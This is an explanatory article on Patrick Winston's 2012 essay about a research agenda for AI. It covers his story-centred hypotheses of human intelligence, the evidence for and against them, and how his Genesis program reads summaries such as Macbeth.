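# Patrick Winston's "The Next 50 Years: A Personal View" and its research agenda for AI

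## Why Winston thought AI had lost its scientific question

*The Next 50 Years: A Personal View* is an eight-page essay by Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on what research in artificial intelligence (AI) should try to find out. It appeared in the first volume of the journal *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, dated July 2012. Winston thought that AI had done very well as engineering but rather badly as science. He wanted the science to produce a computational theory of human intelligence, an account of what the human mind computes and how, precise enough for someone to build it as a program.

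Winston (1943–2019) came to MIT as a student in 1961 and stayed for almost all of his career. He wrote his thesis with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, joined the faculty in 1970 and directed the AI Laboratory from 1972 to 1997. He also wrote an AI textbook that teachers used around the world. According to MIT News in *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies* (2019), he co-founded Ascent Technology, which makes scheduling software for major airports. His role in the company suggests that he wasn't against applications, even though he complained that they had crowded out science.

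Winston belonged to the tradition of symbolic AI, in which programs work on explicit descriptions and rules that people can read. A symbolic program about families might hold the statement "Anna is Ben's mother" and the rule "if X is Y's mother and Y is Z's father, then X is Z's grandmother". The program reaches new conclusions by matching rules against statements. A person can follow every step, but somebody has to supply the rules.

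A neural network works without them. It is a program with many numerical connections, loosely inspired by the links between brain cells. After each example, it adjusts those numbers slightly so that its next answer is closer to the right one. After enough labelled photographs of cats, it can label new ones, though nobody has told it what a cat looks like and nobody can easily find a description of a cat in the numbers.

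In the essay's abstract, Winston searches history for the right questions, starting with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and going back to when our species began to outperform other primates. He settles on two questions. The first is what makes us different from other primates, and he answers that humans became symbolic in a way that made possible story understanding, the deliberate steering of perception, and easy communication. The second is what we share with them, and he points to the brain's "exotic" engineering, in which information flows in all directions at once. He disagrees with Turing, holding that reasoning is only a special case of story understanding. His example of the research that follows from this view is Genesis, a program that reads short plot summaries in English. He ends by predicting that a genuine computational theory of human intelligence will emerge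 within 50 years, provided researchers stick to the right questions.

### Expert performance without common sense

Winston had given his version of the field's history a year earlier, in April 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. The transcript is in InfiniteMIT's *Computation and the Transformation of Practically Everything*. The organiser had asked for a balanced review of fifty years of AI that would insult nobody. Winston told the audience he had spent a month trying to make such a talk interesting before giving up.

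Winston began with Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He called it a tremendous engineering achievement, but said it could not attend a conference about itself because it had no model of itself and so had nothing to contribute on how it worked. An MIT News profile of Winston reported that Watson had answered "Richard Nixon" to a question that asked for a first lady. Winston took such blunders as a sign that the system lacked human-like intelligence, however well it scored.

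Winston also did not regard expert performance by a machine as new. In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program for symbolic integration, the part of calculus that works back from a rate of change to the quantity that is changing. The program applied rules to turn a hard expression into simpler ones until it reached pieces whose answers it already had. According to Winston, it did freshman calculus quizzes about as well as the best MIT undergraduates of the day. In the same year Minsky published "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", with a research plan that ranged from search and matching to probability and learning. Optimism was high. If one student could get this far in one doctorate, people thought, general intelligence was probably a few years away, or a couple of decades at most.

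The inference was bad because researchers had overlooked that common sense is much harder to program than expertise in a narrow technical field. Winston's whole diagnosis starts from this oversight. A calculus quiz requires a limited set of rules that someone can write down beforehand, whereas the knowledge that rules out Richard Nixon as a first lady is a small part of an enormous body of knowledge that people rarely state. The founders who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s had allowed a decade or two to reach their goals, and Winston said they should perhaps have allowed a century or two.

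Winston still saw the 1970s as a time of real progress. He and his MIT colleagues built programs that held a dialogue, learned from single examples, interpreted line drawings and manipulated toy blocks. Each program relied on an explicit model of its small world. Winston admitted that such models were easy to build for blocks and perhaps not so easy for anything harder. The computers of the time were also about 10,000 times slower than the laptop that ran his slides.

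Winston thought later work lacked a habit of mind that he associated with David Marr, a vision researcher who died in 1980. Marr taught that one should first say what problem a mind or program is solving, then work out the general shape of a solution, and only then turn to algorithms and hardware. Winston complained that computer scientists love their gadgets, so when someone invents a clever technique, everyone looks for problems to use it on.

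In the early 1980s companies rushed into expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, while the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overwhelm America by embracing them. Winston remembered huge conferences where people tried to sell the technology to each other, and he called the period a kind of bubble. But in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, his summary of a 1997 business briefing, he described some expert systems of the 1980s as spectacular successes that had paid for themselves within hours. The mistake was to build businesses around a technology instead of around somebody's problem, which is a commercial version of the complaint about gadgets.

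Finally, Winston said that the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 had a profound influence on how AI was funded. Partly for that reason, researchers drifted towards applications and away from asking what kind of computation goes on inside a head. He thought the two decades that followed were a golden age for applied work but "maybe" a "grey age" for progress towards understanding human intelligence, and that it was time to do something about it.

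Winston's account is a participant's recollection, and he gave no figures for the shift in funding. Slow computers, a weakness for gadgets and a change in funders could each explain some of the disappointment, but he did not estimate how much each contributed. By 2011 computers were no longer slow and he still saw little progress on understanding the mind, which suggests that hardware was not the only cause.

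### What he granted to engineering

Winston spoke warmly of AI's applications. He told the same audience that a colleague had assured him AI had won, because nobody could build a large system anymore without some AI in it. He showed three examples: the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, his own company's software for allocating airport gates and staff, and the work of Eric Grimson and his students at MIT. Grimson's group aligned live video with scans of a patient's brain so that surgeons could operate more precisely and do less damage. Winston said this work brought tears to his eyes.

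Winston argued that none of this explained how people think. He made the point most sharply in *The Right Way* (2012), a companion paper to the essay. A team of first-class engineers could build systems that beat skilled adults at chess and *Jeopardy!*, he argued, but nobody could build one with the common sense of a child, and there was still no computational theory of human intelligence.

Winston's complaint contains two claims, one about what programs could do in 2012 and the other about what anybody understood. A later program might show plenty of common sense while its builders remained unable to explain human thinking. Only the second claim would then still hold. Since Winston cared mostly about that claim, a list of things machines have learned to do since 2012 cannot settle whether he was right.

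In the same paper, Winston reviewed earlier approaches. Turing had favored symbolic reasoning, while Minsky had favored many ways of thinking arranged in layers, from instinct up to self-conscious reflection. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought human intelligence was too hard to study directly and wanted to start with insects. Others had tried overall designs for a mind, statistical methods, or neural networks, which Winston called "neural mimicry". He acknowledged that all of these had made important contributions, especially to engineering. But he thought that none had yet shown signs of eventual success, and that the field needed an approach that began by asking what makes humans different from other primates.

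The timing of that verdict was unlucky, because later in 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to recognise what is in photographs, and the boom in neural networks began. A post on the blog New Savanna, *Patrick Henry Winston, “The Next 50 years”* (2024), called Winston "old school" and dismissive of neural nets, and judged that his view had been reasonable until that year. "Dismissive" is a little strong. In his 2011 talk he counted the classic two-volume work on neural networks by James McClelland and David Rumelhart among the seminal works of the late 1980s, though he added that the idea seemed to come around every thirty years or so. In his 1997 summary he had listed neural nets among several important techniques, none of which was the answer by itself. He respected them as tools but did not expect them to explain the mind.

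### Ten years, then thirty, then fifty

Winston had made an earlier forecast in *Why I am Optimistic*, a text on his home page, where he wrote that researchers could discover the computational basis of natural intelligence in "the next ten years or so". The page is undated, but he cites a book from 1996, and Romano and Torrance (1998), in *AI Lab Faculty*, a guide for new graduate students, referred readers to the "discussion of optimism on his home page". That puts the argument between 1996 and October 1998, so the ten years ended in 2008 at the latest.

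Winston had already made this diagnosis in the 1990s, when he considered AI a grand success as engineering but thought it had accomplished much less as science. At that time he blamed a different cause, the assumption that vision, language and movement are mere input and output channels for a reasoning engine somewhere behind them. He thought the intelligence was in the channels themselves. As evidence he cited brain scans in which visual areas become active when people with closed eyes merely think of a letter, and anatomical findings that nerve fibres running one way through the brain have counterparts running the other way. He wrote that progress on this view would be rapid or nonexistent, and that if nothing substantial had happened after five to ten years he would have to conclude that his ideas were not up to the task.

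By that test the ideas failed, since in 2011 he called the whole period grey. But he kept using them. In 2012 he gave the two-way traffic in the brain as his answer to what humans share with other primates, and he reused thinking with the eyes as directed perception. He also added the question of what makes humans unique, and his answer was stories.

Even in the 1990s, Winston used a longer timescale alongside the ten-year one. According to MIT News' *Speakers discuss past, present and future of AI*, he told executives in September 1997 to suppose that the science of AI was a 100-year enterprise begun in 1950. He said that molecular biology had reached its halfway point with the discovery of the structure of DNA, and that AI still had no equivalent. The two timescales are compatible if he meant ten years for the breakthrough and a century for the whole science.

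Winston made two more forecasts in 2012, close together. In the abstract of a talk, *The Right Way Forward* (2012), which was in circulation by early March, he asked whether AI could accomplish in the next two or three decades what its researchers had expected of the previous five. He answered yes, but only with better questions and better hypotheses. In the essay, he forecast a genuine computational theory of human intelligence in 50 years, provided that researchers stick to biologically inspired questions and work towards biologically informed models. The two figures need not conflict, because the old expectations were for machines with general intelligence, and a theory of the human mind is a different and arguably harder goal. MIT's bicentennial in 2061 may also have influenced the choice of 50 years, since Winston had joked at the anniversary symposium about returning to speak at it.

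Winston derived none of these figures from a measured rate of progress, and they are best read as statements of confidence in a research direction. The forecasts also became harder to refute. The 1990s forecast came with a deadline for admitting defeat, but the one in the essay is conditional, so if 2062 arrives without a theory, a defender can always reply that the field asked the wrong questions.

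### One argument in three papers

Winston's research group at MIT, the Genesis Group, lists the essay as one part of a trilogy. The earliest part is *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis*, a 2011 symposium paper. The group describes it as the original vision, with a larger discussion of the Genesis program and of a vision system by Sajit Rao. *The Right Way* presents the same vision but emphasizes method, in five steps that lead from choosing a human ability to drawing general principles from a working program. *The Next 50 Years* emphasizes history, Turing, and how we differ from and resemble other primates.

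The companion papers overlap heavily. The 2011 paper opens under the heading "The Right Way", and Winston reused its first paragraphs almost word for word in the 2012 paper of that name, including the line about chess, *Jeopardy!* and the child. Their agreement is therefore no extra evidence for his diagnosis. The papers are useful because Winston uses them to explain, with definitions and examples, claims that get only a sentence or two in the essay's abstract, beginning with what he thought had happened to our ancestors.

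## What separates humans from other primates, according to the essay

### A late and sudden change

Winston based his account of human origins on the work of Ian Tattersall, a paleoanthropologist. As Winston retold it in *The Right Way*, our ancestors had fairly modern bodies for perhaps 100,000 years but only made simple stone tools and worked with fire, much like the Neanderthals. Then, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they started making art. Tattersall took the art as evidence that humans had become symbolic, and he believed that no other primate ever had.

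Tattersall thought the change came rather suddenly, probably in southern Africa and possibly in a population of a few thousand or even a few hundred people. He thought an evolutionary accident had probably unleashed abilities that natural selection had already produced for other reasons, and that intelligence had not simply grown along with the brain. This account is encouraging for researchers who want to build a mind, because one late addition to a primate brain would be easier to identify than a thousand small improvements.

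The change now looks less sudden in the archaeological record. Winston's examples of early art were the drilled seashells from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which are about 75,000 years old, and the figurines of Brassempouy and cave paintings of Lascaux, both in France, which are some 50,000 years younger. In 2021 archaeologists reported shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco that are at least 142,000 years old, about twice the upper end of Tattersall's range. Neanderthals may have made art too. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts on top of paintings in Spanish caves. The oldest crust was at least 64,800 years old, long before any firm evidence of modern humans there, though other archaeologists dispute those dates.

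The old beads do little to weaken Winston's account, since the change could have been sudden but earlier. He was not committed to a particular date. *The Genesis Enterprise*, a report he wrote with his MIT colleague Dylan Holmes, puts it at about 80,000 years ago (Winston and Holmes, 2018). Neanderthal painters would be a bigger problem, because Winston used Neanderthals as his example of a social, upright primate that never became symbolic. If they did become symbolic, then either the ability arose twice, or they picked it up from us, or it goes back to a common ancestor from hundreds of thousands of years earlier. His comparison with chimpanzees would hold in all three cases, but the last would rule out his idea of a lucky accident in a small African population.

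### Combining two ideas into a third

Winston admitted that calling humans symbolic contributes little to a computational theory. He then drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who suggested that only humans can combine two concepts to make a third, without limit and without changing the original two. Linguists call this operation merge. *The Storytelling Computer* (2019), a Nautilus profile of Winston that draws on interviews from 2017, gives the example of "ate" and "apples", which merge into a single unit that then merges with "Patrick" to make "Patrick ate apples". Because the result of one merge can be used in the next, there is no limit to how long a description can be.

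Winston thought that, to people in AI, this sounds like a capacity to build complex descriptions in some sort of language. He therefore proposed the Inner Language Hypothesis, which holds that humans use a symbolic inner language to construct descriptions of situations and events that are "far beyond the reach of other primates". His 2011 paper had credited merge directly with the ability to describe events, and he gave the inner language a separate hypothesis only in 2012. Winston and Holmes later used the example of a hawk above a field. A person can record that the hawk is hunting, that a squirrel has appeared, and that John believes the hawk is about to go after it. The last description puts an event that has not happened inside an attempt, and the attempt inside John's thought.

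Winston and Holmes cited evidence on this step from the linguist Charles Yang, who compared the speech of young children with the signing of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee exposed to American Sign Language. The children combined words freely in new ways, while Nim seems to have memorised sequences.

In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls in four ways whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts. In three of the four, one call modifies the other instead of just adding to it. So humans are not alone in combining two meaningful things to make a third. But nobody has shown a bonobo using such a combination to build a larger one, and then using that to build one larger still, and Chomsky's claim depends mostly on the words "without limit". Winston and Holmes wrote that other animals either lack the inner language or do not have it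 at anything close to the human level. The second option is a difference of degree, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden origin.

In a 2015 lecture, Winston also described what he considered the greatest experiment ever in developmental psychology, which he associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. A rat watches someone hide food in one corner of a rectangular room, and the experimenter then spins the rat around until it loses its bearings. The rat searches either the correct corner or the one diagonally opposite, because the shape of the room makes those two corners look the same. Small children and adults do the same. When the experimenter paints one wall blue, so that only one corner fits, adults choose correctly, but rats and small children still try both corners. Children begin to succeed at about the age when they start using the words "left" and "right" to describe the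 world. Adults who have to repeat a text aloud while somebody reads it to them do no better than the rats. They report that they noticed the blue wall but couldn't use it.

Spelke concluded that humans have a special ability to combine different kinds of information. Winston interpreted the experiment differently, but still counted it among the reasons to think that building descriptions defines human intelligence. The experiment supports this idea less strongly than he suggested. In 2001 and 2002, other researchers reported that rhesus monkeys, and even small fish, combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a room, so the lack of a language can't be what stops the rat from doing the same.

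### Thinking without speech

People with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, seem to be counterexamples to this idea. In 2000 the psychologists Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who could no longer handle grammar but passed tests of causal reasoning and of working out what other people believe. Winston raised such cases himself in class. According to Nautilus, he told his students that people without a working language cortex can still play chess, do arithmetic and find hiding places, and that he thought they "still have inner language".

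Winston can reply this way because he had always separated the inner language from speech. He argued that the inner language must have come first, since there is no point in talking if you have nothing to say. Winston and Holmes made the same conjecture about aphasia, that the inner language still works and the patient has lost only the machinery that turns it into English and back. The clinical evidence does not rule this out.

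But if the inner language runs independently of speech, as the reply to the aphasia objection requires, it is hard to see why repeating a text aloud should stop an adult from using the blue wall. That result suggests that thought depends on the speech system. Perhaps speech and the inner language both draw on some common resource that repeating a text occupies and a stroke can spare. Winston would have needed an explanation like this, and the room experiment would then show less about language than he supposed.

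The argument about the chimpanzee Nim has a similar problem. Winston and Holmes inferred from his poor signing that he had no human-like inner language. They did not infer the same from an aphasic patient's poor speech, because the patient shows other signs of thinking. That seems fair, but then apes should also be judged by what they can work out and not by what they can sign. Until someone says what an inner language lets its owner do besides talk, researchers can't test for it in apes or patients.

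### Stringing events into stories

Chomsky's suggestion explains how people came to form descriptions. Winston added that they then developed the ability to string descriptions of events into stories. They learned to predict by moving forwards through a remembered story and to explain by moving backwards. Eventually they could combine old stories into new ones that nobody had witnessed, and Winston believed that imagination emerged from this ability. His Strong Story Hypothesis is that "our inner language enables us to tell, understand, and recombine stories" and that these abilities distinguish human intelligence from that of other primates. He called story understanding the centrally important foundation for all human thinking.

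Winston's main argument was that education is full of stories. Parents tell fairy tales, some meant to frighten children into behaving, and schools teach history, literature and religious texts. Students of law, medicine and business learn from cases. Winston said in his 2015 lecture that even in engineering, people who know what they are doing tend to tell stories. His friend Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist, explains a circuit by following a signal as it comes in from the left, passes through a capacitor and reaches a transistor, where it causes the next event.

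The argument from education shows that people use stories a great deal when they teach, but not whether they also think in stories at other times. Archaeology provides limited evidence of when storytelling began. In 2024 Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues reported a painting on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, at least 51,200 years old, in which human-like figures surround a pig. It is the oldest known picture that seems to show a scene, and its age fits Tattersall's range, though older stories may not have left any pictures.

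Winston told Nautilus that the ability to put things in order probably comes from spatial navigation and existed before humans did. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in place and memory, fire in sequence as the rat runs through a maze, and fire in the same sequence again while it sleeps. Winston would ask the neuroscientist Matt Wilson whether the rats were telling themselves stories, and Wilson would say yes. On this view, humans differ from rats in having sequences of descriptions, which they can take apart and put together differently. Winston and Holmes were willing to call a rat's sequence an inner story, as long as nobody confused it with the human kind.

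### A kiss and a table saw

A story leaves out most of what a listener needs to know, so the listener fills it in with common sense. Winston doubted that people get this common sense from anything like a database, since they know a lot that nobody has told them and that they are unlikely to find written down. He thought they generate much of it when they need it.

Winston gave the example "John kissed Mary. Did John touch Mary?" Everyone says yes. According to Winston, people imagine the kiss, inspect the imagined scene with the machinery they use for seeing, and find that the two are touching. They can then store the rule that kissing involves touching and skip the inspection next time. In his other example, a friend who was helping him install a table saw told him never to wear gloves when using it. The advice mystified him until he realized that the blade could catch a glove and imagined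 what would happen next. He had never seen or been told about such an accident, yet he learned the rule in one go, and it did not feel to him like formal reasoning.

Winston drew the Directed Perception Hypothesis from these cases. It holds that the inner language lets people direct their perceptual systems to answer common-sense questions about real and imagined events, and that they gain new common-sense knowledge as a by-product. He saw his view as close to the vision researcher Shimon Ullman's work on visual routines, which are short programs of simple steps that the visual system runs on demand. To demonstrate one in his talks, he showed listeners a map of Africa with the equator marked and asked how many countries it crosses. Hardly anyone knows the number, but hearing the question prompts people to scan along the line and count.

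The kiss is a poor example because touching is part of what "kiss" means, so a blind person with a good dictionary could answer the question. The saw is a much better example, since no definition of a glove mentions spinning blades. But Winston's evidence for what happened in his head is mostly how it felt to him, and people differ in what they experience when they think.

In an earlier talk, transcribed in InfiniteMIT's *Technology Day 2009* (2009), Winston said that people answer the kiss question from "some sort of image, blurry perhaps". But people with aphantasia report that they cannot call up visual images at all, and they manage ordinary life and conversation well. When the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues studied a group of them in 2015, most could still say how many windows their homes had. They said they used "knowledge" or "subvisual" models.

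Winston could answer that the visual system may work without producing an experience. A 2025 study by Shuai Chang and colleagues lends this some support. The researchers scanned people with aphantasia who were trying to imagine simple patterns, and could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern each person was attempting. In people with imagery, this activity resembles the activity produced by looking at the patterns, but in people with aphantasia it did not. So the hypothesis can still hold if it means that people run spatial models of a situation, perhaps with some help from visual areas. It can't be true of everybody if it means, more specifically, that people look at an inner picture and read off the answer.

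### Why the hypotheses need each other

The last of the four is the Social Animal Hypothesis: "Our social nature amplifies the value of story understanding and ..." An outer language was worth having because people had somebody to tell their stories to. Winston suggested that the inner and outer languages may then have evolved rapidly together. Sociability alone was not enough, or other social primates would have become symbolic too.

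In the 2015 lecture, Winston supported the point with an anecdote and an experiment. The computer scientist Danny Hillis had noticed that Marvin Minsky would guess what people were about to say before they finished, and his guess was usually better than their idea. Hillis thought that talking to yourself might work the same way, by bringing together ideas that would otherwise stay apart. In the experiment, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh compared four strong and four weak physics students who talked aloud while solving problems. The strong students scored twice as high and said about three and a half times as much to themselves. Winston pointed out that this does not show that making weak students talk would help them. Eight students is also a very small sample.

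Winston called the four hypotheses inseparable and considered what would happen if one were missing. Without an inner language, there could be no stories or directed perception. A creature with only an inner language might manage some reasoning but could not learn much from others. A system that processed stories without perception would only be shuffling symbols. It might look quite intelligent, but it would have only the information people had given it. Perception without stories could trigger reflexes but could not connect events to explain or predict them. A solitary animal would learn less and have less use for inner or outer language.

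"Inseparable" is too strong a word for what this argument supports. Only the inner language is necessary, and the other three make each other more useful. Winston was unsure how much perception a mind needs. In 2015 he compared a machine without senses to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only through shadows on a wall. He said they are intelligent but their reality is extremely limited. The Strong Story Hypothesis could therefore still be right even if directed perception turned out to be wrong in its details.

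### Reasoning as a kind of story

Winston thought that Turing, as a mathematician, had naturally taken reasoning for the supreme human ability. In his view, researchers then spent twenty or thirty years on reasoning when they should have asked what makes us different from Neanderthals and chimpanzees. He also criticized his own teacher, Minsky, telling Nautilus that Turing and Minsky "thought reasoning is the key, not the byproduct". In the essay's abstract, Winston describes reasoning as a special case of story understanding.

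*The Right Way* uses a recipe as its illustration. A recipe describes a series of events, each of which makes the next possible, and ends with a dish. To follow it, a cook has to understand the series and then act it out. One can treat a plan, a diagnosis, or Sussman's circuit the same way.

But one can treat almost anything as a story, which is a problem for the claim that reasoning about the world is a special case of story understanding. Winston and Holmes defined an inner story as a collection of complex, nested descriptions, usefully connected by constraints such as cause, enablement and time. They said explicitly that it needs no narrative arc, no beginning, middle or end, and no point. A chain of reasoning about the world easily fits this definition, so the claim is true more or less by definition. We learn from it how Winston used the word "story" but very little about the mind. Purely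 mathematical reasoning fits less well. The fact that every prime number above two is odd is not an event and has no cause, so one has to stretch the definition further to include it.

Winston and Holmes recognised this problem elsewhere. They quoted the philosopher Clark Glymour on epicycles, the circles upon circles that early astronomers used to describe the planets' motion. Epicycles can reproduce any path, even a square one, so they don't explain any of them. Winston and Holmes concluded that a good model must exclude behaviour that people do not show, and they applied this rule to their program Genesis. The rule is equally necessary for the Strong Story Hypothesis.

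One version of the claim makes a testable prediction. Winston and Holmes thought that story understanding provides the machinery for problem solving, not the other way round. If so, people should reason better about a sequence of events involving people than about the same logical structure without one. Results from Peter Wason's selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check an if-then rule, give this some support. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that most people succeed when the rule concerns drinkers and the legal drinking age, and almost none do when it concerns letters and numbers. Although familiarity with such rules, or an ability to detect cheating, could explain the result equally well, the experiment could have contradicted Winston's view and did not.

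In Winston's own program, Genesis, however, reasoning is part of story understanding and comes before it, since the first kind of rule his group gave the program was deduction. Winston could reasonably reply that a few simple inferences are far from the deliberate reasoning Turing had in mind, but he would be conceding that some reasoning is more basic than stories.

### What the brains have in common

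Winston gives much less attention to the essay's other question, what humans share with other primates. In the abstract, he addresses it in a single sentence about "exotic" engineering and information that flows in all directions. "Exotic engineering" is also one of the keywords. He doesn't say in the abstract which connections he meant or what the flow accomplishes.

The phrase has a real basis in anatomy. In a simple feed-forward network, signals pass only from input to output. Antikythera's *Ourselves* notes that feedback connections dominate in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Areas that deal with whole objects send signals back to areas that deal with edges and patches of light. This probably appealed to Winston because directed perception would need two-way wiring. If signals ran only inwards from the eyes, a question about a kiss could never reach the visual system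 and direct it. On his account, other primates have the wiring but no inner language with which to use it.

That link is a reconstruction, however, and the wiring is too widely shared to explain much. Human brains consist largely of the same components as those of other mammals, in the same layout and in predictable proportions, and mice also have feedback connections. Winston had also argued in his 2009 talk that questions about what a mind computes are to some extent independent of whether neurons or transistors do the computing, which makes it less clear why a computational theory should include the wiring.

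Winston knew that this half of the programme was unfinished. In his research memo *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (2014), he wrote that "we remain ignorant" of how a shared substrate makes the human differences possible. In December 2018, seven months before his death, he and Holmes described their work on the question as another story, "not yet ready to be told".

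## How the Genesis program was meant to show the way

By 2012, Winston and his students had built Genesis, a program that read stories. In *The Right Way*, Winston used it to illustrate a five-step research method. Researchers pick a human ability, state the computational problems it raises, propose solutions, build an exploratory program, and look for general principles in the result. Then they repeat the process. The order draws heavily on Marr's rule that the problem comes before the technique. Winston and Holmes later explained that the method includes a program because, in their view, no one deeply understands an ability until they can build a model that has it.

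Winston chose the ability to understand a short story well enough to answer questions that the text leaves open, such as why Macduff killed Macbeth. The computational problem was to determine what kinds of description a reader needs for this. The group settled on more than a dozen, including class, change, movement, cause, goal, belief and mood, which Winston collectively called Genesis's inner language. The group also counted how often the program used most of them. Movement along a path was among the first kinds they included because it is common in language, but Winston found only one explicit case in six test stories, the wood that came to Dunsinane.

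### How Genesis finds revenge in *Macbeth*

Winston's summary of *Macbeth* has eighteen short sentences and never mentions revenge. A program called START, which Boris Katz and his students had developed over 25 years, first translates each sentence into relations between things. "A bird flew to a tree", for example, becomes an act of flying with the bird as agent and the tree as destination. The group wrote everything they gave Genesis in English, including the rules, so that they could keep the knowledge if they had to rewrite Genesis from scratch.

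Genesis then applies common-sense rules. An ordinary rule applies whenever its conditions hold. For example, if X kills Y, then Y becomes dead. Genesis uses a rule with "may" only to explain an event it can't otherwise explain, as in "Henry may kill James because Henry is angry at James". A rule with "cannot" blocks a conclusion. Harm normally makes people unhappy, but a "cannot" rule stops Genesis from concluding that a murdered man is unhappy.

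The stated events, the inferred events and the links between them form the elaboration graph. This is the part of it that leads from the murder of Duncan to the death of Macbeth:

| Element of the graph | Where Genesis gets it |
|---|---|
| Macbeth murders Duncan | The summary |
| Macbeth harms Duncan | A rule that killing people harms them |
| Duncan is Macduff's friend | The summary |
| Macbeth harms Macduff | A rule that harming people also harms their friends |
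| Macbeth angers Macduff | A rule that harming people angers them |
| Macduff kills Macbeth | The summary, with a "may" rule to link it to the anger |
| Macduff harms Macbeth | The rule that killing people harms them |

Genesis next searches the graph for concept patterns. The simpler of Winston's two patterns for revenge is "X's harming Y leads to Y's harming X". The program starts from a harmful event and checks everything one link away, then two links away, and so on, until it finds the victim harming the perpetrator or runs out of links. Here it starts from Macbeth harming Macduff and arrives at Macduff harming Macbeth, so it reports revenge.

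The chain depends on a guess, because nothing in the summary links the killing to Macduff's anger. Without the "may" rule, Genesis would find no path and therefore no revenge. Winston's second pattern is stricter because it requires the victim to want to harm the offender. No such wish appears in the graph he printed for *Macbeth*, so only the looser pattern fits. Winston was happy to have both, since he thought the right definition of revenge depends on who is thinking.

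For *Macbeth*, Genesis used 33 explicit statements and 16 rules to make 16 inferences, and found seven concepts. One was a Pyrrhic victory, since the murder first makes Macbeth a happy king and then leads to his death. The group had concentrated on about two dozen stories, with about two dozen rules and a dozen concept patterns in all, and Winston was surprised that so little knowledge was enough. This is less surprising given that the same people wrote the rules and the summaries. For example, the *Macbeth* summary mentions that Duncan is Macduff's friend, which is exactly the fact that the chain of inferences needs.

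The method's fifth step had produced little by then. In 2011 Winston admitted it would be a stretch to say any principles had emerged, and in 2012 he claimed only "hints of principles".

### A cyberattack and two verdicts on a killing

Winston's best evidence that the rules applied beyond Shakespeare was a story about Estonia. In 2007 the Estonian government moved a Russian war memorial, and a cyberattack then brought down much of the country's web. Genesis made 26 inferences from 11 statements about these events and again found revenge. It also compared the harmful acts on a scale that political scientists use to rate how hostile or cooperative an act is, and classed the revenge in *Macbeth* as tit-for-tat and the cyberattack as an escalation.

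Winston writes in his summary only that "someone" attacked the networks, but in the graph the attacker is Russia. Genesis seems to have inferred the culprit from the motive. Many readers would do the same, though a careful one would remember that Russia's involvement was a guess.

Two people can also read the same story differently, and Winston modelled this by running two readers side by side, named Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde. In the 2012 paper, Dr. Jekyll has the rule "James may kill Henry because James is not sane" and concludes that Macduff killed Macbeth in an act of insane violence, while Mr. Hyde has the rule about anger and concludes that the killing was revenge.

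Winston connected this with a study by the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, in which Chinese students tended to attribute violence to the situation and American students to something wrong with the killer. The 2012 paper mistakenly reverses the labels, presenting insanity as the more Asian explanation. In the lecture *The Story Understanding Story*, Winston (2014) attributed the revenge explanation to the Asian reader and insanity to the Western one, which fits the study.

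Awad's master's thesis, *Culturally based story understanding*, which Winston supervised, took the idea further. In one of its examples, a Chinese student in America murders his professor and a fellow student, and someone asks whether he killed the other student because America is individualistic. The simulated Eastern reader has that belief about America, adds it to the story, and can then complete a chain of causes that ends in the murder, while the Western reader lacks the belief and cannot. Because the group wrote both readers' beliefs, the example shows how different beliefs could lead to different judgements, but not that real readers judge this way.

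### Telling stories and filling gaps

In the essay's abstract, Winston adds that Genesis tells stories "in a listener-aware way" and uses precedents to fill gaps in a story. He described both abilities in more detail in a 2014 memo.

Genesis tells a story using a model of what the listener already knows. It can state what the listener would otherwise miss, explain it, or teach the general rule behind it. In Winston's example, the listener knows hardly anything, so Genesis explains that Macbeth becomes king because a successor becomes king when the old king dies. The program can also slant a story. When someone asks it to make the woodcutter in *Hansel and Gretel* likeable, it emphasises some sentences and deletes others so that he looks good and everyone else looks bad. These examples come from a 2014 thesis by Winston's student Sila Sayan, so the essay must have described an earlier version.

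Another student, Matthew Fay, worked on filling gaps in stories. His program matches up the events of two stories using a method from molecular biology, where researchers use it to line up similar genetic sequences that have pieces missing. Fay paired a story about the Tet Offensive in the Vietnam War with one about an Arab-Israeli war. In both, one side knows of preparations for an attack but comes to believe that no attack will follow. The Vietnam story then includes the Viet Cong's attack, but the other story ends before that point, so Genesis adds that the Egyptians attacked the Israelis. It also fills gaps in the Vietnam story from the Israeli one. These additions can be wrong, because two wars that begin alike may end differently.

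### Answering a question from a video

Winston had less to report on directed perception. He considered his examples, the kiss and the table saw, too hard for the vision systems of 2011. His colleague Sajit Rao had started with simpler actions such as jumping, throwing and giving. In each frame of a video, Rao's system picks the fastest of three objects and works out its speed, its direction and what it touches. It recognises an action by its typical pattern of movement, contact and shifts of attention. Rao's group first wrote the patterns by hand and later had the system learn them from labelled examples.

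The two programs could sometimes work together. If a user told Genesis that one student gave a ball to another and asked whether the other student took it, Rao's system could recall a stored video of someone giving a ball and find that the same scene also counted as taking, so Genesis could answer yes. This is a modest version of Winston's kiss example, and he admitted that it did not work regularly. Because the method relied on a recording, it could not have worked out the danger of the glove and the saw, which Winston had only imagined.

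### The limits Winston admitted

Winston was open about what Genesis could not do. START failed on complicated sentences, so people had to write the stories in simple English. The group also supplied every rule and concept pattern by hand, although Winston wanted the program to discover its own. He thought the hardest problem was handling large amounts of knowledge "with humanlike finesse".

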